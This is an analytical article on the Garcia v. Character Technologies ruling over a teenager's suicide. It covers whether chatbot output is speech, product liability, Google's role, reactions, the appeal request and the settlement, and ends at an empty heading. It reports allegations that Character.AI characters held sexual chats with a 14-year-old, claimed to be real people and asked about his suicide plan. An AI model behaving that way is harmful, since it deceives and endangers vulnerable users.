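# Reactions to Judge Anne Conway's Ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

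## The lawsuit and what the judge decided

Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024. For most of the year before, he had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users exchange messages with AI-generated characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the text the chatbot produces is speech. This mattered because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and courts can count a damages award as a restriction, so a company sued over speech has a strong defense.

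The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, previously worked at Google on LaMDA, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that learns from text how to generate text. In 2021 they wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to form Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death, the company announced that Google would license its model and rehire both men. The price is usually reported as $2.7 billion, which PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder* attributes to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. By January 2026 Shazeer was co-leading Gemini, Google's flagship AI model, and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and Character.AI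 agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

Conway signed the 49-page order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) on 20 May, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida filed it the next day. In it, she recounted Sewell's story as his mother, Garcia, alleged it. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mainly with characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months, Garcia says, he was addicted. He withdrew to his room, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

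The order dates the last day of these events to 28 February 2025, which must be a misprint, because Garcia's lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024), filed the original complaint on 22 October 2024. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* dates the death to February 2024.

### What a motion to dismiss tests

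Garcia amended her complaint in November 2024. Character Technologies moved to dismiss it on 24 January 2025, according to Garcia's (2025) written testimony to the US Senate, and the other defendants filed their own motions. A motion to dismiss asks the court to end a lawsuit before either side has to produce evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws every reasonable inference in her favor and decides whether the law would give her a remedy. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Twombly* in 2007 and *Iqbal* in 2009, added that the claim must be "plausible" without relying on labels or bare legal conclusions. *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) examines the effects of that change.

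A plaintiff who survives the motion has proved nothing yet. When Conway let through a claim that Google had profited from Sewell's data, she remarked that discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, might show the allegation to be untrue. A defendant can also raise a failed legal argument again once there is evidence to support it. But *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal at this point. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal and did not get it. Garcia's allegations never went to trial because the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle.

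### Whether the output is speech

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim in the case. "The medium makes no difference," Character Technologies' lawyer Jonathan Blavin wrote in the motion, as Courthouse News reported. He pointed to earlier lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. The company relied on listeners' rights, the public's own First Amendment interest in receiving speech, so it did not have to claim that a chatbot has rights.

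Garcia's lawyers replied that output without a human intention behind it is not speech. They also cited a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had claimed free-speech rights for him in a dispute over a business license. The judges said that Blackie was not a person. Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced because the cat's owners had never made an argument based on listeners' rights (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*).

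Conway first asked whether the company could invoke its users' rights. A party may normally assert only its own rights, but courts relax the rule for sellers. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Craig v. Boren*. Oklahoma had banned the sale of weak beer to men under 21 while letting women buy it at 18. The Court allowed a beer vendor to challenge the law on behalf of her young male customers, because they would indirectly lose their rights if the threat of penalties stopped vendors from selling to them. Conway thought Character Technologies stood in the same position, since Garcia was trying to restrict its distribution of the app to users, and she ruled against Garcia on this point. In a footnote, she cited the talking cat case to support the view that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights of its own.

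That did not settle the matter, because users have a First Amendment right to receive the output only if it is speech. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." They had compared talking to a Character.AI character to talking to a computer-controlled character in a video game, or to another person on social media, and the Supreme Court has extended First Amendment protection to both media. For Conway, the decision depended on *how* the app resembles those media, and she faulted the defendants for saying only that it does.

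As an example of a developed analogy, she quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia reasoned there that games communicate ideas through familiar literary devices, such as characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with the virtual world. A company whose product consists of characters and dialogue might have used that passage. The order doesn't mention that California had conceded that video games qualify for protection, which makes *Brown* weaker support for the company because the Court was not settling a contested point. It also omits Scalia's statement, a few lines later, that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears, which is close to what Blavin was arguing.

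Garcia wanted the court to require an intent to convey a message. The defendants objected that this requirement comes from the test for expressive conduct, which courts apply to acts such as flag burning and not to words. Conway agreed about the requirement's origin, but reasoned that the test exists to find out whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve the same protection. From this she inferred that speech itself must be expressive, which is the most important step in her reasoning. The defendants therefore still had to show that the chatbot's words express something.

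For help with that, Conway turned to Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a dispute over Texas and Florida laws on social media platforms that the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent back to the lower courts. Barrett compared two ways of removing posts. In the first, people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them. The algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. In the second, the owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and tell it to remove whatever is "hateful". Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if an LLM decides what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, at least at this stage of the litigation.

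Barrett's concurrence gives Conway limited support. Barrett was writing about the removal of other people's posts, whereas a chatbot composes new text. She also left her question open, writing that the answers in a given case might cast doubt on a company's First Amendment claim or might vindicate it, and that the analysis was "bound to be fact intensive". Conway also made a small slip in quoting her, replacing "human beings'" expressive choice with "[the entity's]". Barrett's contrast depends on the human being, and "entity" can also mean a company. The change does little harm, though, because Conway went on to quote in full Barrett's question about "a human being with First Amendment rights".

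A motion to dismiss is a poor place to answer a question that depends on facts. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had made this argument in an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) supporting Garcia. The clinic also argued that LLM output should not qualify as speech because no human intent lies behind it, but Conway did not go that far. She wrote in the heading of her discussion that the court is not prepared to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". In support, she cited a recent decision from her own district, in which the judge declined to dismiss a claim in its "infancy" when there was no binding authority (rulings a court must follow) and the persuasive authority (rulings it may follow if convinced) was split.

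Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech. She held that the defendants had not yet shown that it is, and they kept the right to argue the point again.

### The app as a product

Garcia also brought product liability claims, which seek to hold a maker legally responsible for harm from a defective product. Florida accepts a strict form of this liability, in which the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. But the claims must involve a "product", and the defendants said Character.AI was a service.

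The legal text that Florida follows doesn't define "product", but it gives examples, including an automobile, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, and they disagree about social media platforms. Conway drew on a Florida trial court's 2022 decision in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The court accepted the app as a product because his claim came from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it.

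Conway sorted Garcia's allegations the same way. She classed the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide as content. She treated the other allegations as alleged design defects: the app did not confirm users' ages, it had no reporting mechanism, users could not exclude indecent content, and the company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. She reasoned that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but that the alleged defects made those conversations possible. She therefore concluded that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

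Garcia had been working toward this distinction in her March 2025 response, which Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* covers. She blamed the defendants for designing a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, would behave as it did. Design and content overlap, though. The human mannerisms include a character's stuttering or typing "Uhm", which users see only as words in the output. Conway counted these mannerisms as design and did not discuss the overlap.

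### Google, the founders and the remaining claims

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway kept Google in the case on two theories. The first treats Google as a component part manufacturer, a company that supplies a part of a finished product and can be liable for harm the product causes. Conway accepted this theory because Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without the specialized chips in Google's cloud service. She would not have accepted it if Garcia had alleged only that Character Technologies used technology resembling LaMDA, which Google had made public.

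The second theory is aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. On knowledge, Conway pointed to the allegation that Google's own researchers had reported dangers in LaMDA, the model Garcia says the founders built Character.AI on. The inference from LaMDA's dangers to Character.AI's would have needed proof later. On help, she pointed again to the cloud service, which Garcia says Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs. She contrasted this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for services it offered to everyone, including the Islamic State.

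Shazeer and De Freitas separately objected that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction were missing, but argued that the founders had dominated the company so thoroughly that the court should treat them and the company as one. Conway denied their motions but let them refile after 90 days, so that Garcia could first gather evidence on the point.

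Alphabet, Google's parent company, left the case. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) listed this among the claims Conway dismissed, which is accurate, but Garcia had asked for it herself at the hearing on 28 April. The only claim that the defendants defeated was intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. The wrongful death claim went forward without separate discussion. Conway gave these grounds for the rest:

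| Claim | Result | Conway's ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Goes forward | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control |
| Negligence per se (breaking a Florida law against online sexual exploitation of children) | Goes forward | Neither side had argued properly whether the chats simulated sexual activity |
| Failure to warn | Goes forward | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers |
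| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Goes forward | Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Goes forward | It was too early to say that access to the app was adequate payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Out, with no leave to amend | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and it was directed at Sewell while Garcia was not present |

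## How the plaintiff's lawyers and the companies responded

On the day of the ruling, Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia and the founder of the Tech Justice Law Project, called it "historic" and said it set "a new precedent for legal accountability across the AI and tech ecosystem". The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, published her statement. Camille Carlton, who works at the Center, called the ruling a "tidal shift" and a "wake-up call" for AI developers. Jain also said that Silicon Valley should "impose guardrails before it launches products to market" (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Associated Press).

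Garcia's lawyers had good reason to celebrate, because the ruling let her seek evidence from both Character Technologies and Google. Character Technologies had asked Conway to hold that the First Amendment barred every claim, which would have ended the lawsuit before the company handed over any documents. Jain told ABC7 News, in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025), that the legal arguments had been hard because there was "very little precedent" to guide her team.

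Jain's remark about guardrails has some support in the order's negligence ruling, though not in the part about speech. Conway allowed the negligence claim, reasoning that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. She quoted a Florida Supreme Court decision under which anyone who creates such a risk must "either [...] lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken". A developer who takes that seriously would want safeguards in place before launch. The word "precedent" is harder to defend, because no other judge has to follow a trial court's order.

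Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center and also represents Garcia, called the ruling "precedent setting" in Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) and said it was the first time a court had ruled "that AI chat is not speech". Conway had not ruled that, and the article's headline is wrong in the same way. Bergman added that "we still have a long hard road ahead of us". He was more accurate when he told Law360 that the court "did not pick winners or losers" and had simply let the case move forward. There, he called it historic that Google could be liable as a component part manufacturer.

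Bergman explained his view of chatbot output more fully that autumn in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He said the output is not meant to communicate any person's thoughts, because the technology is "purely a process of statistical correlation". In his view, a programmer may use an algorithm to pursue a specific speech objective, but a chatbot gets some rough parameters and then "it's on its own". Conway took a similar contrast from Justice Barrett.

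The argument that no human intention lies behind the characters' output is in tension with Garcia's product claims, which blame the company for choices it made, including giving the characters human mannerisms. The more the company shaped how its characters talk, the harder that argument is to make. Her lawyers could reply that deciding how a character sounds is different from deciding what it will say to a particular child.

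### The Tech Justice Law Project's list of takeaways

Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) opens with a fair account of the speech ruling, stating that the defendants "failed to convince the Court" that constitutionally protected speech had caused the harm. Its list of takeaways goes further than that account.

The Project wrote that the First Amendment "does not apply here" and that the outputs are unprotected because no human intention lies behind them. Conway held neither. She left open whether the output is speech, and she did not adopt the requirement of human intention that Garcia's own lawyers had argued for. The Project also wrote that the outputs were "nothing more than words strung together by probabilistic determinations". Conway used the phrase "words strung together by an LLM" to describe what the defendants had failed to explain.

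The Project also correctly reported that Character Technologies may assert its users' speech rights, even though that part of the ruling went against Garcia. It accurately said that Conway relied on Barrett's concurrence, though Barrett had raised a question there without answering it.

The Project's takeaway on product liability was that "Character.AI's LLM is a product". Conway concluded that the app was a product, and only so far as Garcia's claims arise from the app's defects. In discussing Google, she treated the LLM as built into the app, and she accepted as an alleged defect that it behaves too much like a person. But she did not hold that an LLM is itself a product, and a lawyer who cited the order for that would be overreading it. The Center for Humane Technology was more careful, saying that AI systems "can, in fact, be considered products under the law."

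The Project's takeaway about Google is the most accurate, because the wording makes clear that nobody had proved the allegations. The Project wrote that it had "sufficiently alleged" that Google gave significant help and knew of the harms.

The Project was wrong to say that Shazeer and De Freitas "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction due to their personal involvement in the product". Conway had not decided whether she had jurisdiction over them. She wrote that Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" the theory that the founders and the company were one and the same, and she used the words "if the Court has jurisdiction" in a footnote. Personal involvement would not have been enough anyway. Under Florida law, Garcia had to show that the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper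 purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

In August 2025, after the 90 days Conway had set, one of the founders asked again to leave the case, arguing that he had never done business in Florida. Garcia opposed the request in December, according to the case chronology in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The case settled a month later.

### What Character Technologies and Google said

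Character Technologies played the ruling down. "The law takes time to adapt to new technology and AI is no different," a spokesperson told Courthouse News, adding that the court "was not ready to rule on all of Character.AI's arguments at this stage". This statement describes the speech question more accurately than Garcia's lawyers did, but it omits that Conway rejected its argument that the app is purely a service and let all but one of the claims against the company go forward. The company said it would keep fighting the case, Brittain reported for Reuters in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*.

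The spokesperson also listed safety features. Legal Newsline gave the fullest list, which includes a separate version of the LLM for users under 18, "parental insights", filtered characters, notices about time spent on the app and more prominent disclaimers. The company also said it had protections to detect and prevent conversations about self-harm, and that these might include a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline.

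The timing of these features limits how much they can help the company's defense. Payne noted that the company announced its guardrails for children and its suicide prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. Sewell had died almost eight months earlier, and Garcia's claims concern the app as he used it in 2023 and early 2024. The features are relevant to another of her aims, though, because she was asking for more safety measures as well as money.

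One of her complaints was that the app did not verify users' ages, and a separate model for minors protects only the minors whom the company can identify. In October 2025 the company went further, announcing that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introducing a new age-verification system. Nolan reported that lawyers for the families suing the company told Fortune they were concerned about how the ban would work and about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had come to depend on the chatbots.

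Google spokesperson José Castañeda said the company "strongly" disagreed with the decision. Courthouse News quoted him as saying that "Google and Character AI are entirely separate". He denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it."

Google and Character Technologies were separate companies with close ties. According to Garcia's allegations in the order, Google began supplying cloud services to Character Technologies in May 2023 and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. The licensing deal and the founders' return to Google came later. In its motion, Google described its role as an investor and service provider. Garcia also alleged that the founders had started work on their company while still at Google, that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built" there, and that the founders left to bypass Google's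 safety protocols and protect Google's brand.

By denying the claim about component parts, Castañeda disputed the factual basis for one of the two theories that kept Google in the case. The denial doesn't show that Conway was wrong, because she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Garcia made the allegation about the model's origin "on information and belief", which is how a plaintiff pleads something she believes but cannot yet document. Discovery might have shown that Castañeda was right.

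His statement is a much weaker answer to the other theory, aiding and abetting, because a company can aid a wrong without creating, designing or managing anything. Google answered that theory with an argument about the kind of help it gave, and raised that argument again in court.

### The request for an immediate appeal

In June 2025, both companies asked Conway for permission to take an interlocutory appeal, meaning an appeal before the case ends. According to FIRE's case page, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b) lets a trial judge allow this if the order involves a controlling and debatable question of law and an early answer might significantly shorten the case.

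Character Technologies wanted the appeals court to decide whether its users have a First Amendment right to receive information from generative AI. It called this a "novel legal issue" and argued that the ruling could affect the ability of "millions of Americans" to engage with ideas through AI (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025). It also warned that the ruling could chill innovation and free speech. *Character.AI seeks quick US appeals court decision on AI speech protections* (Miller, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the public and the "nascent AI industry" would benefit from "appellate guidance now, not later".

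In May the company had told reporters that the court was not ready to rule on all its arguments, but now it described the order's "holding" as a matter of national importance. Both descriptions have some merit, since a judge who declines to recognize a defense leaves the defendant facing the lawsuit without it. But an appeals court usually reviews what a trial judge has decided, and Conway had decided very little about speech.

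Google asked for a review of the aiding and abetting ruling and a pause in the case in the meantime. In its motion to dismiss, it had argued that Garcia alleged only "a general service, available to numerous other business customers". NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, quoted that passage in an amicus brief supporting Google's request. Conway had read the complaint differently. She wrote in her order that Google's services were available only to "highly sophisticated parties", and if Google was right, her contrast with the 2023 Twitter case failed.

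Four groups of outsiders asked to file amicus briefs on whether to allow the appeal. Conway turned them all down in early July, saying such briefs were unhelpful for that decision, according to *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (Mealey's, 2025).

Sewell's family opposed the appeal. They argued that the First Amendment questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but that answering them early would do little to advance the case, as Mealey's reported in *Family* (2025). Their tone was more restrained than in May, when their lawyers called the decision historic. The two positions are compatible because § 1292(b) requires more than an important question for an early appeal.

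In July, Conway refused to let Character.AI and Google appeal immediately. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she did so because the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and because a review would require that court to analyze the plaintiffs' factual allegations.

The first reason is easy to understand for Google, which would still have faced the claim that it was a component part manufacturer even if it had won on aiding and abetting. It is less obvious for Character Technologies, which had argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. The explanation is probably that much would have remained undecided even if the court had ruled that the output is speech. Some speech has no constitutional protection, and a claim about missing age checks may not restrict speech at all.

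The second reason fits how Conway had handled the speech question from the start. She had relied on a concurrence that called for close attention to facts, and so far she had only allegations. Google's dispute with her was also partly about facts, because it depended on how far Google had tailored its service to one customer. After her refusal, the companies had to continue litigating in her court, and they settled six months later.

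### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled. Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, says the agreement covered Garcia's lawsuit and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that in Garcia's case it included both founders as well as the two companies. The parties did not disclose the terms. Nolan reported that the filings described a "settlement in principle", with the details still to be completed, and contained no admission of liability.

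At first, Character Technologies and the families' lawyers declined to comment to Fortune, and Google did not respond to Fortune or CNN. Nearly a week after the news broke, Character Technologies and the Social Media Victims Law Center said in a joint statement that the families would continue their "education and advocacy efforts" and that the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" over the past year.

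Bergman, the Center's founder, had earlier accused the company's developers of having "refused to provide even basic protections against misuse and abuse", in a case summary that Legal Newsline quoted. The company had since changed its app, most obviously by banning minors from open-ended chats. But parties often negotiate the wording of a joint statement as part of a settlement, so the praise is weak evidence of what Bergman's firm thought of those changes.

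It is unclear whether the parties ever finalized the deal. The court dismissed and closed Garcia's case after the January notice. On 10 April it gave the parties more time either to request an agreed final order or to reopen the case, which suggests that they had not finished by then. These dates come from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026), signed on 11 June, which mentions no final judgment or payment. The court threw out a claim by Newsome Law, an Orlando law firm, for a share of whatever the family received, because the firm's own records contradicted it.

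Character Technologies declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). If the company still owed the families money then, they would probably have to claim it alongside its other creditors. The bankruptcy would not by itself cancel anything that Google or the founders had agreed to pay.

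## What legal commentators disputed

Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's order, but lawyers and scholars kept arguing about it. They mostly disputed whether a chatbot's output is speech. They also disagreed about whether treating it as speech would have defeated Garcia's lawsuit, and whether a court can separate an app's design from its content.

### Whether output is speech

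Conway had complained that the defendants did not explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor who blogs about internet law, answered in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is "literally the definition" of speech. He thought the open question was who the speaker is. The defendants had avoided that question by relying on their users' right to receive the output, which Goldman compared to writing in the passive voice. He could see why, since a company that never claims to publish the output can still deny being its publisher if sued for defamation. But he thought the defendants had given up some of their best arguments, because companies have free-speech rights of their own.

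Goldman's definition is too simple. Contracts consist of words, and courts routinely enforce them without a First Amendment analysis. Meetali Jain, Garcia's lawyer, argues in the Columbia Journalism Review that "there is a distinction to make between words and speech" and that only speech deserves protection. Conway had similarly said that the output must be expressive.

In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Clay Calvert thought the Supreme Court had already answered Judge Conway in *Brown*, the video game case, because chatbot characters communicate ideas through dialogue, as game characters do. Users help shape the conversation, but Justice Scalia had dismissed a similar point about games by noting that choose-your-own-adventure books have let readers determine the plot since at least 1969.

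The comparison is imperfect because people wrote every page of those books, while an LLM generates new sentences. Calvert replied that algorithms have long driven game characters' responses, but his examples, such as "if-then" scenarios, are rules that a programmer sets in advance.

Calvert had a stronger objection, which was that Justice Barrett's concurrence concerned other people's posts. Conway had accepted that the rights at stake belonged to users, so Calvert found it odd that she relied on a passage about editors' choices. Conway would probably answer that users can't have a right to receive speech unless there is speech to receive.

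Jane Bambauer, a First Amendment and tort scholar at the University of Florida, thought Barrett's reasoning itself was wrong. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, she argued that a Disney superhero movie is still speech even if the studio chooses everything in it to please paying audiences. She also pointed out that Conway referred to "ideas or expressions within the app" when discussing product liability. That is weak evidence of what Conway thought, because she adapted the phrase from the Florida decision about Lyft's app.

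The blog's founder, Eugene Volokh, had asked whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing criticism of Governor Ron DeSantis. Bambauer repeated the question and answered "Of course not." The example is hard for anyone who says that AI output is never speech. It is less of a problem for Conway, because she had not said that and because a lawsuit over a child's death does not single out a political viewpoint as such a ban would.

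### The briefs on the appeal request

Several advocacy groups filed amicus briefs supporting the request for an immediate appeal, which Conway declined to consider. The free-speech group FIRE (2025) argued that the output carries the expression of both the developer and the user, because developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it produces what they want, and users steer it with their prompts. To support this, FIRE quoted Garcia's complaint, in which she alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters. FIRE also argued that Barrett's concurrence is not law because she wrote only for herself.

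FIRE also pointed to the people who have sued AI companies for defamation. Defamation requires a false statement, so if output isn't speech, a chatbot can't defame anyone. A court could avoid that result by treating a harmful falsehood as a product malfunction, though it would then have to decide whether the constitutional limits on defamation suits still applied.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital rights nonprofits, took no position on who should win. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Center for Democracy & Technology* (2025) traces the human decisions behind a chatbot, from labeling training data to writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its replies. Developers also pay reviewers to grade draft answers and could, for instance, tell them to reward answers critical of abortion. The chatbot's output would then reflect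 the company's views even though nobody at the company wrote it.

CDT and EFF also argued that users have a right to receive chatbot output, whatever the status of the sender and even if there is no human author. They drew on a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Justice Brennan wrote in a concurrence that the Court did not have to decide whether foreign governments had a right to send the propaganda, because the addressees had a right to receive it. The obvious objection is that people wrote the propaganda. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026), a student law journal article, concedes this but would have courts ask only whether what reached the user carried meaning, a test that chatbot output would nearly always pass.

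NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, the two technology trade groups, based their argument mainly on the effects on business. NetChoice warned in its summary of their brief supporting Character Technologies that legal uncertainty could deter investment. It also said the order had held that chatbot output is unprotected, which Conway had not decided. Uncertainty is a reason to want an appeals court to rule, but it has no bearing on how the court should rule.

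### The case that nobody is speaking

Scholars who deny that output is speech have gone further than Conway did. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) describes LLMs as mathematical functions that repeatedly predict the next piece of text. It argues that because the models do not intend to communicate, there is no speech to protect and therefore little or nothing for users to claim a right to receive. It adds that no binding American decision has extended speech protection to something created without significant, intentional human involvement.

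Atkinson and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and they accept that protection becomes more likely as developers direct a model more closely. Character.AI's characters are more closely directed than such models. But Atkinson and colleagues say that output may be speech only when the developer steers the model toward a particular output, and a company that makes a character sound like a *Game of Thrones* queen hasn't chosen what that character will tell a particular user.

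The law professor Peter Salib had reached a similar conclusion before Conway ruled. Salib (2024) rejects theories that treat the output as the speech of the AI or its programmers, because when an AI produces text, "no one thereby communicates". Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy propose a "speech certainty" test, under which speakers must know what they are saying when they say it. That test may exclude too much. CDT and EFF gave the example of ELIZA, an early chatbot whose creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote its rules by hand. He could not have known everything it would say, because it often quoted its users, but its questions about their parents still reflected his choices.

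The Colorado law clinic TLPC, which supported Garcia, compared free speech with copyright, which does not protect material that no human created. But copyright gives authors control over their work, while the First Amendment protects audiences as well as speakers.

AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, by Daniel Lyons, responds that courts already protect corporate and anonymous speech. Lyons writes that courts have required expression to be communicative but have never required a human to produce it "at the point of utterance". Atkinson and his colleagues could accept that history and still say that people were somewhere behind the words in every case so far.

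Becca Branum of CDT raises a practical objection in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026). Branum imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate and leaves it posting for weeks. If the law protected only human expression, someone would have to decide whether those posts counted as human expression. Software for detecting AI-written text is unreliable and wrongly flags non-native English speakers more often. Platforms might demand proof of identity instead, and people would lose some anonymity.

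This is a good argument against a general rule that AI output is never speech, but it has little bearing on Garcia's case, where nobody doubted that a chatbot had written the messages. Branum accepts that a court can determine human involvement in a single lawsuit once it has the evidence. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, proposes that courts do this by asking how much of the training data came from people and how much prompts shape the output. Mwafulirwa expects chatbots to pass this test for now, since "the human link remains unbroken".

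### Whether protection would have ended the case

FIRE told Conway that a ruling that the First Amendment protects chatbot output might end the lawsuit. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, disputed the assumption behind such arguments, telling Bloomberg Government that output can be speech and still be "incitement or threats or sexual exploitation", which the First Amendment does not protect. She noted that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Garcia's lawyers had made a similar fallback argument in March 2025.

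Franks blamed the confusion partly on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. She said thirty years of decisions under that law had encouraged people to treat everything online as speech.

Volokh (2024) argued in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, written before Garcia sued, that AI output is probably protected but remains subject to existing limits, such as defamation law. Discussing the chatbot lawsuits, he told Bloomberg that much great literature manipulates its readers' emotions and that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically. He did not want juries to decide that such a portrayal was unreasonable because a tiny fraction of the audience might harm themselves.

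Bergman, another of Garcia's lawyers, found it "repugnant" to suggest that a minor has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". His objection points to a difference between the cases, though it doesn't answer Volokh's worry about juries. Unlike Shakespeare, who wrote for the public, a chatbot replies to one person and can receive information about that person that no playwright receives about someone in the audience. According to the lawsuit, a character had asked Sewell whether he had a plan for suicide.

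The same difference matters for the negligence claim, which Garcia could have lost even if the output were not speech. FIRE cited a 1979 Florida case in which a court refused to hold television networks responsible for a minor's alleged addiction to violent programs. Bambauer's 2023 article *Negligent AI Speech* suggested that courts start by treating AI output like Google search results or mass media when deciding what duties a company owes, according to James. Conway relied on foreseeable risk instead, and a company that can detect talk of suicide in a conversation has more control over that risk than a television network does.

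In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) describes the tests that would have applied to speech outside the exceptions. A law aimed at a message faces strict scrutiny, so the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available. Few laws survive this test. A rule with some other aim, such as protecting users' data, faces an easier test called intermediate scrutiny. Despite the title, Lyons rates Garcia's chances under strict scrutiny as dim, because she blamed the chatbot's words for her son's death, which he says makes her claim "as content-based as liability can get".

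Lyons supports this with *Snyder v. Phelps*, in which the Supreme Court protected people who picketed a soldier's funeral with anti-gay signs. But the Court relied heavily on the fact that the signs addressed matters of public concern, and it said that speech on purely private matters often receives weaker protection. A chatbot's private messages to a 14-year-old are very different from a public protest. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) has a similar weakness. It urges readers to acknowledge the tragedy without abandoning free-speech principles, and compares the case with earlier ones about disturbing speech, including Maoist propaganda.

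CDT and EFF were more cautious than FIRE. They wrote that recognizing output as speech would not settle how strictly courts should review restrictions on chatbots or rule out liability. That seems right for Garcia's case. A ruling for the company would have made some of her claims much harder to win, but a court would still have had to consider the exceptions and decide which claims were about speech.

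### Whether design can be separated from content

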